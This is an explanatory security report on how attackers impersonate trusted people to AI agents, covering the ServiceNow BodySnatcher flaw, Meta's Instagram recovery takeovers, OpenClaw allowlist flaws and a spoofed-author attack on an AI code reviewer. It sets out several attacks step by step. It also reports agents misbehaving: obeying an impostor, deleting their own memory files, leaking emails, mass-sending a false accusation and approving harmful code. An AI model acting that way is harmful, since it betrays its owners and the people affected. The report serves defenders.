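If ticket numbers are predictable, an attacker can also send one email to a hundred ticket addresses at once and place an instruction in every conversation that is open. With that instruction, the attacker can ask the agent to summarise the conversation and send them the summary.

Text from a company's website can mislead an agent in the same way. Some agents answer questions using pages that a program collects from the company's site. In one example, a stranger's forum comment about a non-existent discount code became a source for the agent's answers. In another, the attacker registered the username "sitemap" and so controlled a page that the program read on every visit. The program treated pages at the company's web address as the company's own writing, even though the public could write on them. One agent read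 a file that the attacker had uploaded as a profile picture and treated it as the company's record of a special offer.

A human reviewer and the agent may read different text. An email can contain both a formatted and a plain-text version, and an attacker can make them different. The reviewer then sees an ordinary password reset request while the agent reads an instruction in the plain-text version. Hidden text can have the same effect. In a related attack, an AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser followed invisible instructions while helping a victim write a reply, and leaked a code to the attacker. The researchers reported this to Google, which marked it "Won't Fix".

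### Requiring a login before the agent acts

Companies can fix these flaws one at a time, but requiring customers to log in can prevent most forged account requests. Northmill's agent could still answer general questions by email. If Price emailed to request his billing statement or a change of delivery address, the agent would ask him to sign in to the customer portal and confirm the request there. The software would then take his account number from the login session and ignore any address in the email.

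An attacker could no longer reach Price's account with a forged From line, a second From address or an automatic reply, because none of these logs the attacker in. Price might receive an unexpected message asking him to confirm a request, but the agent would do nothing until he confirmed it. Copying in another address would also fail if the portal showed the statement only to the person who logged in.

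The agent's tools have to enforce this rule. If a tool accepts any account number the model supplies, an attacker could log in to their own account and persuade the agent to open Price's. The tool should get the number directly from the session, so the model can't change it. Northmill would still need to check that a member of staff had approved the refund, because logging in proves only that the customer may request it.

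After the 2024 disclosure, Zendesk advised companies to use two-step identity verification and to put support addresses on a subdomain. GitLab's *Ticket Processor* describes how the company's support desk handles requests to remove another user's two-factor login. The system checks that both people's email addresses have the same domain, that the requester owns a paid group on GitLab and that the other user belongs to it. If the request passes these and several other checks, the system starts a further verification step, so a matching email domain isn't enough to get the protection removed.

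Requiring a login makes support less convenient, especially for customers who could otherwise settle everything in one email. It also can't help people who contact support because they have lost access to their accounts. For them, the company needs another way to establish identity. If it sends a code, the code has to go to an email address or phone number that was already on the account, because an attacker could put their own in the request.

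## Help-desk agents that took an email address as proof of identity

Until October 2025, a stranger who knew an employee's email address could bypass the login in ServiceNow's help-desk software, give instructions as that employee and have an AI agent carry them out. Large companies use this software for the internal desk where employees report faults, order hardware and reset passwords. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw and named it BodySnatcher. Its public identifier is CVE-2025-12420.

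### How ServiceNow matched a chat to an employee

Suppose Northmill runs its help desk on ServiceNow. Its employees can write to ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, from Slack without opening ServiceNow itself. A connecting program passes their messages to the Virtual Agent API, the interface that outside software uses to reach the chatbot. For each message, ServiceNow has to decide two things:

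1. Is this a genuine connecting program? The program can prove it by presenting a secret, which works like a password for software.
2. Which employee is writing? A feature called auto-linking matches the outside chat user to a ServiceNow account, and the chatbot then acts with that account's rights.

When ServiceNow extended this interface to AI agents, it shipped new connection settings that handled both steps badly. The secret was the same for every customer and never changed, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any customer that had those settings active. Auto-linking then required only an email address. If a message contained the secret and the address of Northmill's IT administrator, ServiceNow treated the rest of the conversation as the administrator's.

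Single sign-on (one company login for all its applications) and multi-factor login (which adds a second proof, such as a code from a phone) would not have helped Northmill, because the API assigned the administrator's identity without requiring a login.

AppOmni considers the risk from these two mistakes alone "relatively minimal". An impostor could send a message to a human support worker under the administrator's name, which might work as phishing. But the impostor couldn't read any reply, because replies went to a preset web address.

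### From a false identity to an administrator account

ServiceNow's AI agents made the false identity much more useful. Costello found an internal workflow that started agents, and he could call it through the same interface. An agent only had to be active, even if the company had never made it available in a chat channel. One of the example agents that ServiceNow supplied could create records in any table of the database, including the tables of users and their permissions. Costello's demonstration went as follows:

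1. He sent a message with the shared secret and an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow linked the conversation to the administrator.
2. In the same message, he told the agent to create a new user and make that user an administrator.
3. The agent asked for confirmation before creating the user. Costello couldn't see the question, but he waited about ten seconds and sent his approval.
4. The agent asked again before granting the administrator role, and he approved that too.
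5. He set a password for the new account through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logged in.

The agent asked for confirmation because ServiceNow had set the record-creating tool to "supervised" mode. Asking the user to confirm can catch an agent's misunderstandings, but an impostor who can answer in the same conversation can simply say yes.

Even a model that screened requests more strictly would have found little evidence of forgery, because the software had already attached the administrator's identity to the conversation and creating users is part of an administrator's job.

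According to AppOmni, requiring single sign-on for the new account wouldn't have been enough either, because the impostor could have told the agent to enable direct login. The impostor could also have had the agent build a new interface that gave access to the company's data without any login.

### ServiceNow's account and AppOmni's

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025 and says ServiceNow fixed it and emailed customers on 30 October. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, appeared on 12 January 2026 with a description by ServiceNow. The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Some reports give 9.8, which Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-12420* lists under an older version of the scoring system.

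The flaw affected Now Assist AI Agents, which ServiceNow fixed in versions 5.1.18 and 5.2.19, and the Virtual Agent API, which it fixed in versions 3.15.2 and 4.0.4. AppOmni gives the earliest affected version of Now Assist AI Agents as 5.0.24, while ServiceNow gives it as 5.0.26. ServiceNow updated the installations it hosts, but customers who run the software themselves had to install the update.

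ServiceNow says someone without a login could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. Its description doesn't mention the shared secret, the email address or the new administrator. Those details come from AppOmni, which calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. AppOmni sells a product for securing ServiceNow's agents, so it has an interest in that ranking. TechInformed recommends that companies assessing their exposure use ServiceNow's more conservative wording as the baseline.

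Costello told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers had been at risk, because they all received the example agent by default. ServiceNow lists only certain versions of the two components as affected.

According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" in an entry it added to the public record on 14 January. But Costello warned that the conversation logs don't show whether the user was an impostor, so an investigator would need other clues, such as an unfamiliar internet address in the transaction logs or a new account with an outside email address. An attack could therefore have gone unnoticed, though nobody has reported one.

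### How much the AI agent contributed

AppOmni argues that AI agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws". The shared password and the missing identity check would have been mistakes in a system without AI, but the agent let an attacker use them to take over the system rather than only send misleading messages. Costello told TechInformed that an attacker can do more at a company that has built more agents with powerful or sensitive abilities.

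The argument is persuasive for this case, but much of the danger came from the agent's tool, which could write to any table. An ordinary program with the same access would also have been dangerous if an impostor could use it. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category for software that has more power than it needs.

The language model also contributed to the attack. Virtual Agent's older workflows could follow only paths developers had laid out, but the agent could plan a task from a written request. Granting the role required the new user's internal ID, which Costello couldn't see because the replies went elsewhere. He had asked the agent to create the user and grant the role in a single request, so the agent already had the ID and filled it in.

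ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent. AppOmni warns that these changes don't fix companies' own integrations, which may contain the same mistakes. It advises companies to review new agents before using them and to switch off old ones. ServiceNow's tools flag agents that nobody has used for 90 days.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords (Meta, 2026). Meta also began offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

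On 31 May, instructions for taking over Instagram accounts began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, released by pro-Iranian hackers, that claimed to show the method:

1. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be in or near the target's home town.
2. They requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
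3. They asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which they controlled.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the code let them reset the password.

The disguised location was presumably meant to make the request look normal. In its March announcement, Meta had described another AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Appearing to be near the owner's home would remove the first of those signs.

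404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the takeovers coincided with the hackers' claims and affected the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force and the retailer Sephora. Meta spokesman Andy Stone wrote, "This issue has been resolved and we are securing impacted accounts," according to Fast Company Middle East's *Hackers found a way to make Meta’s AI hand over Instagram accounts*.

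Meta gave its fullest explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. The company wrote that the AI tool had "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". The system failed to check that the email address in the request matched the one on the account, so it sent password reset links to addresses not connected to the accounts.

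Meta told Maine authorities that the breach had affected 20,225 people and dated it to 17 April, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). That was 44 days before Meta discovered it. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound because some logins may have come from the accounts' real owners.

### What remains in dispute

Experts told Reuters that the attack on Meta's support chatbot was a form of prompt injection (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified, and faulted Meta for letting a support bot skip through the whole recovery process. Willison's view fits the reported steps better, since the attackers asked for what they wanted in the chat and hid no instruction in material the assistant was reading. *Meta confirms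 thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from the newsletter this week in security, nevertheless describes the chatbot as tricked, and also reports Meta's statement that the tool worked properly.

Meta hasn't published the code, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was left to the model. But ordinary software can check exactly whether an address matches the one on file. If Meta's explanation is right, the software should have rejected the request however the model handled the conversation. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift made a similar criticism, telling Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

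Reports conflict on whether two-factor login stopped the attack. Quartz (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that attackers could bypass it. Meta said attackers could log in only if the account's owner hadn't turned it on. The hackers also said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor login, even though they had reason to exaggerate its power. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that hackers could request a password reset even for protected accounts. This may explain some of the confusion, since an attacker who resets the password still needs the second factor to log in.

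Meta said it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hijackings continued a day after the company declared the problem solved. Meta's letter doesn't discuss those reports. In it, the company promises to fix the email address check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

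### What each check proved

At ServiceNow, the software had accepted the false identity before the model received the request. At Meta, the attacker openly supplied a new address, and the recovery process accepted it as a way to prove ownership of the account.

| | ServiceNow | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplied | The shared secret and an employee's email address | A username and a new email address |
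| What this proved | The attacker knew the secret | The attacker could read mail at the new address |
| What the system inferred | The attacker was the employee | The attacker owned the Instagram account |

Neither attack required a forged From line like the ones attackers used with support tickets. ServiceNow read the employee's address from a field that the attacker filled in, and the attacker controlled the address given to Meta.

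### What account linking requires

To link an outside identity to an account safely, the system needs proof from someone who already controls the account. When Ruth Hale first contacts Northmill's help desk through Slack, for example, the process could work like this:

1. The chatbot sends her to Northmill's normal login page, where she signs in with her password and second factor.
2. The page shows which Slack account is asking for access and asks her to approve the link. She needs to see the account because a stranger could send her a request to link theirs.
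3. ServiceNow stores Slack's stable ID for her account, an identifier she can't change, beside her employee record.
4. For later messages, ServiceNow looks up that ID and ignores any email address in the message.

AppOmni says multi-factor login at the linking stage would have stopped BodySnatcher. Companies can require it in ServiceNow's settings, but the script that makes the link must also run the check and verify the result. AppOmni recommends an authenticator app over text messages, since criminals can take over a phone number.

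Even a well-made link can't establish who wrote every later message. Someone can write as Hale by stealing her Slack session, or by stealing the connecting program's secret if that program can name any Slack user. A separate secret for each customer limits the damage from a stolen one, but Northmill should also require fresh authentication before the agent does anything privileged, such as creating an administrator. Hale would sign in again, see exactly what the agent was about to do, and approve that one action. This is called out-of-band confirmation, because the approval happens somewhere the person writing in the chat doesn't control. In Costello's demonstration, the real administrator would have received the request and could have refused it.

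On Instagram, changing the recovery address is a privileged action, because whoever controls that address can reset the password. Before accepting a new address, Meta could require a code sent to the existing one or approval from a device that is already logged in. Comparing addresses, as Meta plans to do, protects the account but doesn't help an owner who has lost access to the old mailbox.

For those owners, Meta could send every contact on the account a warning that includes a way to stop the change, then wait several days before accepting the new address. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, wrote on X that she had received several reset requests and that her password had still changed without her knowledge. She told Reuters it took about 5 to 10 minutes to get her account back. A waiting period also relies on somebody seeing the warning, which may not happen with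 an account like the Obama White House's, inactive for more than nine years.

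## Chat display names and the OpenClaw allowlists

A chat message normally comes from an account whose holder has logged in, so an agent that takes instructions through chat has better evidence of who sent them than one that reads email. It can lose this advantage if it identifies senders by display name, which the account holder can usually change at will, as in email. The account's ID stays the same when the display name changes.

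| Platform | What the account holder can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Display name | User ID |
| Slack | Display name | Member ID, a code beginning with U |
| Telegram | @username, which is optional | Numeric user ID |

Any member of a company's Slack workspace can take a colleague's display name, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* explains. Only one account can hold a given Telegram username at a time, but *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) points out that somebody else can claim a username after its holder gives it up. If Ruth Hale gave up @ruthhale, an agent that still obeyed that username would obey its next holder.

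### An impostor named Chris

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks testing agents that took most of their instructions through Discord. The researchers had built them with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat platforms, files and a command line. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Ash, the agent that reset its own email account, belonged to a researcher called Chris.

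On 10 February, one of the twenty participants tried to take control of Ash:

1. The participant repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris.
2. The participant changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID was still the same and refused.
3. Still using the name "Chris", the participant opened a new private channel with Ash. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there. It accepted the participant as its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages, and it complied with privileged requests such as shutting down.
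4. The participant told Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, personality and records of the people it had dealt with. Ash did so.
5. The participant then gave Ash a new name and reassigned administrative access by adding new instructions.

The last two steps did so much damage because OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions in ordinary text files. Shapira and colleagues explain that the software adds several of these files to the model's input on every turn, and that Ash could edit all of them. Anyone who could give Ash orders could therefore have it rewrite the rules about whose orders to follow.

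The participant's user ID was the same in both channels. According to OpenClaw's Discord documentation, the software includes the sender's ID with messages from server channels so that the agent can easily mention people in its replies. Ash therefore probably had the ID in the private channel too. In the first channel, Ash could compare the ID with that of the person it had just refused, but in the second it apparently had no other ID to compare it with. Noticing a changed name is easier than recognising the owner, which requires knowing the owner's ID in advance.

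Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in any channel. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also reads email and other chat services would need a reliable identifier for the owner on each of them. The model could also fail to compare the IDs. Ordinary code can compare them before the message reaches the model and attach the result to the message.

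Impersonating the owner helps only with requests that the agent would refuse from anyone else, and these agents often obeyed strangers. Another participant got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. He claimed to be in a hurry and asked for the list in a precise format, but he did not pretend to be Chris. Knowing Chris's user ID would have helped Ash protect those emails only if Ash also followed a rule that only Chris could ask for them.

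### A false accusation sent to every contact

Nine days after the takeover, when the two-week test had ended, Shapira impersonated Chris in the same way. She told Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm Chris and all Jews. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", after the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. She instructed Ash to warn all its email contacts and ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

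Ash sent the accusation to its full mailing list and to others outside it. According to the researchers' log, it contacted more than 52 agents. Ash also tried to post on Moltbook, but the site had temporarily suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several participants wrote to Shapira to ask about the message.

Chris could restore Ash's files, but nobody could unsend the emails. A recipient who checked the sender would have found that the message did come from Ash. If Shapira had named a real person, that person would have had to persuade everyone on the list that the accusation was false.

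### How far the experiment generalises

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures could happen and did not measure how often they do. Several participants tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found that a private channel worked. The researchers did not record every failed attempt, so their study gives no success rate.

Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A researcher tried a different kind of impersonation on the agents Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher emailed them as their owner, Andy, claiming that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts and asking them to ignore the "fake Andy" for the time being. Both agents recognised the email as an attempt at manipulation and refused.

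Doug and Mira identified Andy by his Discord user ID, which is better than going by his name. But to check the story, they messaged that same account to ask whether it was still Andy's. The reply was "I am still me, your creator," and they took this as proof, although a thief who controlled the account could have written the same sentence. They also treated each other's agreement as extra confirmation, even though both were relying on the same account.

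The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug objected that these were "authentication methods you control", which is a good reason to refuse them. But the same objection would have prevented the real Andy from regaining his agents' trust if someone had stolen his account. The owner needs to arrange another means of confirmation in advance, because the agent can't safely accept one proposed by whoever is messaging it.

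The set-up also went against OpenClaw's own security advice. According to that advice, OpenClaw agents are not meant for several users at once, and people the owner doesn't trust should not have direct access to the agent's chat channels. The researchers let strangers talk to the agents, gave the agents an unrestricted command line and allowed them to change their own instructions. An operator who follows the advice restricts who can write to the agent, usually with an allowlist, so the agent's security depends on how the allowlist identifies people.

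### Allowlists that accepted a name

An OpenClaw setting called "allowFrom" lets the operator list the people an agent will obey. Each chat platform has its own connector, a piece of code that receives messages and compares their senders with the list. The connector makes this comparison without the language model, so a model with better judgement would not correct a mistake.

The connector for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can run on their own servers, had a simple version of the flaw. Nextcloud sends two fields with each message, a stable ID and a display name. The connector accepted a match on either:

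```
Before the fix:  allow if sender_id is in allowFrom
                 or if display_name is in allowFrom

After the fix:   allow if sender_id is in allowFrom
```

Suppose Hale's stable ID is "rhale" and the operator correctly lists it. Another user could still pass the second test by changing their display name to "rhale". The error was in the connector, which compared the listed ID with the wrong field of the message.

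The flaw affected versions of the connector up to 2026.2.2, according to OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), a 17 February entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.6. Operators had to install this connector separately, so the flaw did not affect every OpenClaw user.

The Telegram connector accepted usernames as well as numeric IDs. Its developers had intended this, so their automated tests could not reveal it as a security flaw. One test checked that someone whose username was on the list could give the agent orders in a group. Suwansathit and colleagues report that the fix reversed this test, which now checks that the connector blocks such a person.

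OpenClaw fixed the Telegram flaw in version 2026.2.14, as OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) recorded on 18 February. The connector now rejects usernames. To keep existing installations working, OpenClaw also added a repair tool that looks up which Telegram account holds each listed username and replaces the username with that account's number. If someone else has already taken over a username, the tool could give that person permanent access, so operators should check the results.

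On Discord, an impostor might not even have needed to copy the listed name exactly. The connector simplified names before comparing them, and different names could end up the same, according to GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026), published on 3 March. OpenClaw's documentation describes the simplified form as lower case, with hyphens in place of spaces, so "Ruth Hale" and "ruth-hale" would both become "ruth-hale".

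### The Slack and Discord flaws

In June 2026, four months after the Telegram fix, records of the same kind of flaw appeared for Slack and Discord. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53823* (2026), published on 12 June, the Slack flaw let someone with a workspace account gain an allowlisted person's access to the agent by taking that person's display name. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.3. The Discord flaw worked the same way, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), published on 16 June, lists 2026.5.7 as the first fixed version.

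To exploit the Slack flaw, an attacker had to know or guess a name on the list. Colleagues in the same workspace could often guess one, since the person who runs an agent is an obvious candidate. According to SecureLayer7, the attacker gained all the access intended for the listed person, including the right to approve commands before the agent ran them. As in the ServiceNow attack, requiring approval in the same chat would therefore not have stopped the impostor.

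Before the fix, operators could protect themselves by putting only Slack IDs in their allowlists, as OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) advises. That entry also lists build 2026.5.3-1 as affected, so installing a later version is safest.

Accounts differ on where the mistake occurred. SecureLayer7 describes the connector as comparing the sender's display name with the list each time a message arrived. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* places the mistake at startup, when OpenClaw converted the names on the list into IDs. Suppose an operator at Northmill has listed "Ruth Hale":

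1. An attacker changes their own display name to "Ruth Hale" and waits for OpenClaw to restart.
2. On starting, OpenClaw searches the platform for an account with that name.
3. If the search returns the attacker's account, OpenClaw stores that account's stable ID as Hale's.
4. From then on, the connector checks every sender by stable ID, and the attacker passes.

The attacker could then change their name back, because the connector no longer checks it. The agent might refuse requests from Hale herself. Someone reviewing the message-handling code would see a correct comparison of IDs, because the error was in the step that determined which ID to store.

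OpenClaw's Slack documentation fits this account. According to it, the software converts allowlist entries to IDs at startup when it has the necessary access, then matches senders by ID first. Looking up a name is less risky if it happens once, during setup, while the operator can see which account the software found. Repeating the lookup unsupervised at every restart gives an attacker a new chance each time.

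OpenClaw's developers had tried to discourage the use of names before these flaws became public. OpenClaw's *fix(security): warn on Discord name-based allowlists in audit* left names working on Discord but added a warning to the program's security check. OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* went further and turned off direct matching by name unless the operator enables the setting "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching". The accompanying documentation still described the conversion of names at startup.

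### Why fixing one connector left others exposed

Suwansathit and colleagues examined the security advisories published for OpenClaw, which numbered 190 by late February 2026. Of these, 35 concerned the connectors, and they fell into three groups:

- 13 concerned allowlists that a sender could get past because the connector relied on a changeable name.
- 10 concerned connectors that did not properly verify that incoming messages came from the chat platform.
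- 12 concerned connectors that leaked credentials or passed unsafe content to the agent.

The 13 allowlist flaws affected Telegram, Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage, among others. Different developers had written the connectors, following each platform's documentation, and OpenClaw had no shared code for checking whether a sender was on the list. Each developer had to decide which field to compare, and often chose a human-readable one. When OpenClaw fixed the Telegram connector, the Slack code did not change.

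Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for checking senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. The function would have had to check the right field, since a mistake in it would have exposed every platform at once. But the developers would have had only one function to review, and one correction would have protected everyone. To prevent the startup flaw as well, the same rule would have to cover the code that reads the allowlist from the settings.

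Most of the fixes were easy to write because the developers only had to delete the comparison with the name. Finding every place that needed a fix was harder. Philip Garabandic, a security engineer, used an AI-driven tool to search the code for mistakes resembling those in earlier advisories, according to IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026). The tool flagged the connectors for Slack, Discord, Matrix, Microsoft Teams and Zalo, a Vietnamese chat app. IANS reported on 8 June that OpenClaw had addressed all five findings.

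The records for the other three connectors appeared over the following weeks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53857* (2026) covers Zalo, where the attacker had to be a friend or contact, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) covers Matrix. OpenClaw fixed the Teams connector in version 2026.5.12, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-62224* (2026). OpenClaw's version numbers appear to be dates. If they are, the Slack fix came eleven weeks after the Telegram fix, and the Teams fix came more than a week after the Slack fix.

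The severity ratings are little help in deciding which of these flaws to fix first. The Slack and Discord flaws each received 8.6 out of 10, while the Teams flaw received 2.3, although their descriptions are nearly the same. The raters assumed that an impostor could do serious damage through the agent on Slack but cause only minor effects on Teams. The damage at a particular company depends on what its agent can do.

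Counts of these flaws also vary with the definition. CertiK, a security firm, found more than 60 ways past OpenClaw's allowlists, across more than 20 messaging platforms, up to March 2026. That figure includes flaws with other causes, such as confusion between privilege levels, so it is compatible with the 13 that Suwansathit and colleagues attribute to changeable names. Their collection had grown to 470 advisories by mid-April, 119 of them about the connectors.

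Because of the 10 verification flaws, even a stable ID may not prove who sent a message. Many platforms deliver a message by sending a web request to the agent's software. If the software doesn't check the platform's signature on the request, a stranger can send a forged request containing Hale's real ID, and an allowlist of IDs won't stop it. The connector for Twilio, a phone and messaging service, had an option to skip this check in some circumstances, which its documentation described only as "less secure". OpenClaw removed the option.

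Other developers have avoided names from the start. The setup guide for Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, tells operators to list Slack member IDs and explains how to find them. Looking up an ID takes longer than typing "Ruth Hale", and a list of codes is hard for people to check. A settings page could show the current display name beside each ID, as long as the software uses only the ID to authorize users.

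### Threads with several speakers

Even an agent that identifies every sender correctly can act for the wrong person when several people share a conversation. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster Beede presented at DEF CON 34, describes a month of attacks on two agents that a company was already using. Saturday helped employees with IT and security, and DevBot helped software developers. In Slack threads with several participants, an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data.

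Such a leak could start when Hale asks an agent in a shared thread to find her emails about Kestrel Tools, and the agent uses her access to search her mailbox. A colleague then asks, "What did they say about the price?" The agent treats this as part of the same task and searches Hale's mailbox again for the colleague. An allowlist would admit both people because they are real employees with real accounts.

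To prevent this, the software needs to record who sent each message and use only that person's access to answer it. The agents Beede tested did not always do this. In another case of the confused deputy problem, they carried out some actions through service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person and had more access than the employee making the request.

Beede also found that an agent could still reach GitHub after a user had explicitly disconnected the two. In another attack, an agent posted a complete phishing message to a channel that all staff could read. Employees who read it would have seen their company's own assistant as the sender.

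A model can confuse speakers even when it is given the correct ID for each message. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent called Flux read its own earlier posts on Discord, which carried its user ID, and concluded that a second copy of itself was in the channel. It began publishing its source code so that the two could compare. The confusion took about six minutes to resolve.

The agent also has to consider who will see its answer. If Hale asks about her own emails in a shared thread, she is entitled to the information, but others in the thread may not be. While handling the secret password, Ash promised to "reply silently via email only" and then revealed on a public Discord channel that the secret existed. Code that controls the agent's replies could prevent such leaks by sending anything from a private mailbox to the person who asked, in a direct message.

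## Commit authors and bot accounts on GitHub

Git, the program that most software projects use to record changes to their code, has no login. Each recorded change, called a commit, contains an author's name and email address, and whoever makes the commit can set both to anything. GitHub, a site that hosts such projects, does require people to log in before they propose a change. A proposed change therefore comes with both the name of the account that submitted it, which GitHub has authenticated, and the name of the commit's author, which it has not.

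### One change, two names

Suppose Northmill publishes a small open-source program that reads invoices. Joan Pike maintains it, so she decides which changes go in. A stranger with the GitHub account quickfix-dev copies the project, edits the code and sets the author's name to Pike's. The stranger then opens a pull request, which asks the project to merge the change:

```
Pull request
  opened by:   quickfix-dev

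Commit
  author:      Joan Pike <joan.pike@northmill.example>
  committer:   Joan Pike <joan.pike@northmill.example>
  date:        9 March 2026
  message:     Fix rounding error in invoice totals
  signature:   none
```

The stranger had to log in as quickfix-dev to open the pull request, so GitHub can confirm that line. *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, a field-by-field guide to commits, explains that the names, date and message are all free text, so GitHub can't confirm them. Git records an author and a committer separately because people often submit patches that someone else wrote, so a mismatch between the two doesn't prove forgery.

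GitHub can make the forged name more convincing. It links commits to accounts by email address, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, so the stranger's commit would link to Pike's real profile. The link gives nobody access to the project, so a forged author name is useful only against a person or agent who reads it and can approve the change.

*GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a real commit forged in the name of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. The commit appears at a web address belonging to actions/checkout, a component that many projects use, but nobody ever merged it into the project. GitHub shares stored commits between a project and its copies, so a commit in a stranger's copy also opens under the original project's address. The commit's identifier is a hash of its contents. Nobody can forge the hash, but it doesn't show who wrote the commit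 or whether the project accepted it.

### What "Verified" adds

Pike can sign her commits with a private key, much as a mail server signs email with DKIM. If she adds the matching public key to her GitHub account, GitHub checks the signature on each signed commit she pushes and labels the commit "Verified".

An agent could still misread the label, or its absence. By default, GitHub shows no label at all on an unsigned commit, so the forgery looks like any of the many honest commits that nobody signed. Pike can turn on a setting called vigilant mode, which flags unsigned commits in her name. Under the definitions in GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit that names Pike as its author gets these labels:

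| Who signed it | Pike's vigilant mode off | Pike's vigilant mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No label | Unverified |
| Pike | Verified | Verified |
| quickfix-dev, as committer | Verified | Partially verified |

In the bottom row, the stranger leaves Pike's name in the author field but enters their own as committer and signs with their own key. Unless Pike has turned on vigilant mode, GitHub shows her as the author and labels the commit "Verified", although she had no part in it. An agent that relies on signatures has to check whose key signed the commit.

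A commit also keeps its "Verified" label after the key that signed it is revoked. Suppose a thief copies Pike's private key on Monday and uses it to sign and push a commit, and Pike revokes the key on Tuesday. The commit stays "Verified" because GitHub keeps the result of its original check. This is reasonable, since old commits would otherwise lose their labels whenever contributors changed keys or left. GitHub also records when it verified each signature, so an investigator could look for commits verified while the thief had the key.

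A valid signature also doesn't show who wrote the code. Claude Code Action lets Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, work on GitHub projects. According to its *Security* page, Claude's commits are unsigned by default, but a project can give it a signing key from someone's account. GitHub then labels the commits "Verified" and attributes them to that account, even though Claude wrote them.

A project can refuse all unsigned commits to its main branch, which would block the stranger's first version but not the one signed with the stranger's own key. The rule also causes trouble for honest contributors, because GitHub's "Rebase and merge" option for pull requests rewrites their commits, and GitHub can't sign the new versions without their private keys. GitHub suggests doing this kind of merge on one's own computer instead. Mailing lists break DKIM signatures in much the same way.

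### The reviewer that trusted "industry legends"

In April 2026 the security company Manifold Security demonstrated an attack on an AI code reviewer that used Claude. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, which summarises a report by The Register, describes what happened:

1. Manifold set the author name and email address on a commit to those of a trusted developer.
2. It submitted a harmful change under that name to an automated review process.
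3. Claude approved the change without verifying that the code was safe.

Under the workflow's instructions, the reviewer had to approve requests from "recognized industry legends" automatically. This exception depends on authorship, with no check on the evidence. It doesn't list the trusted authors, so the model has to decide who counts as a legend. Claude apparently recognised the name, and the rule didn't require it to verify that the commit came from that person.

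The rule is therefore mostly to blame. A short script with a list of famous programmers would have approved the same commit. The model had a chance to stop the attack by objecting to the code or pointing out that anyone can type a name into Git. But it was following the project's instructions, which made the author's fame a sufficient reason to approve.

To find out how much the model contributed, a researcher could submit the same harmful change four times:

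| | Unknown author | Famous author |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule about authors** | Does the model spot the harmful code? | Does a famous name make it less careful? |
| **"Approve legends" rule** | Does the rule affect other reviews? | Manifold's demonstration |

If Claude were given no rule and still rejected the change from an unknown author but approved it from a famous one, the model itself would be giving famous people an easier review. SC Media describes only the bottom-right case, so we can't tell from the article whether this happens. We also can't tell how often Claude would follow such a rule, because the article gives no number of attempts.

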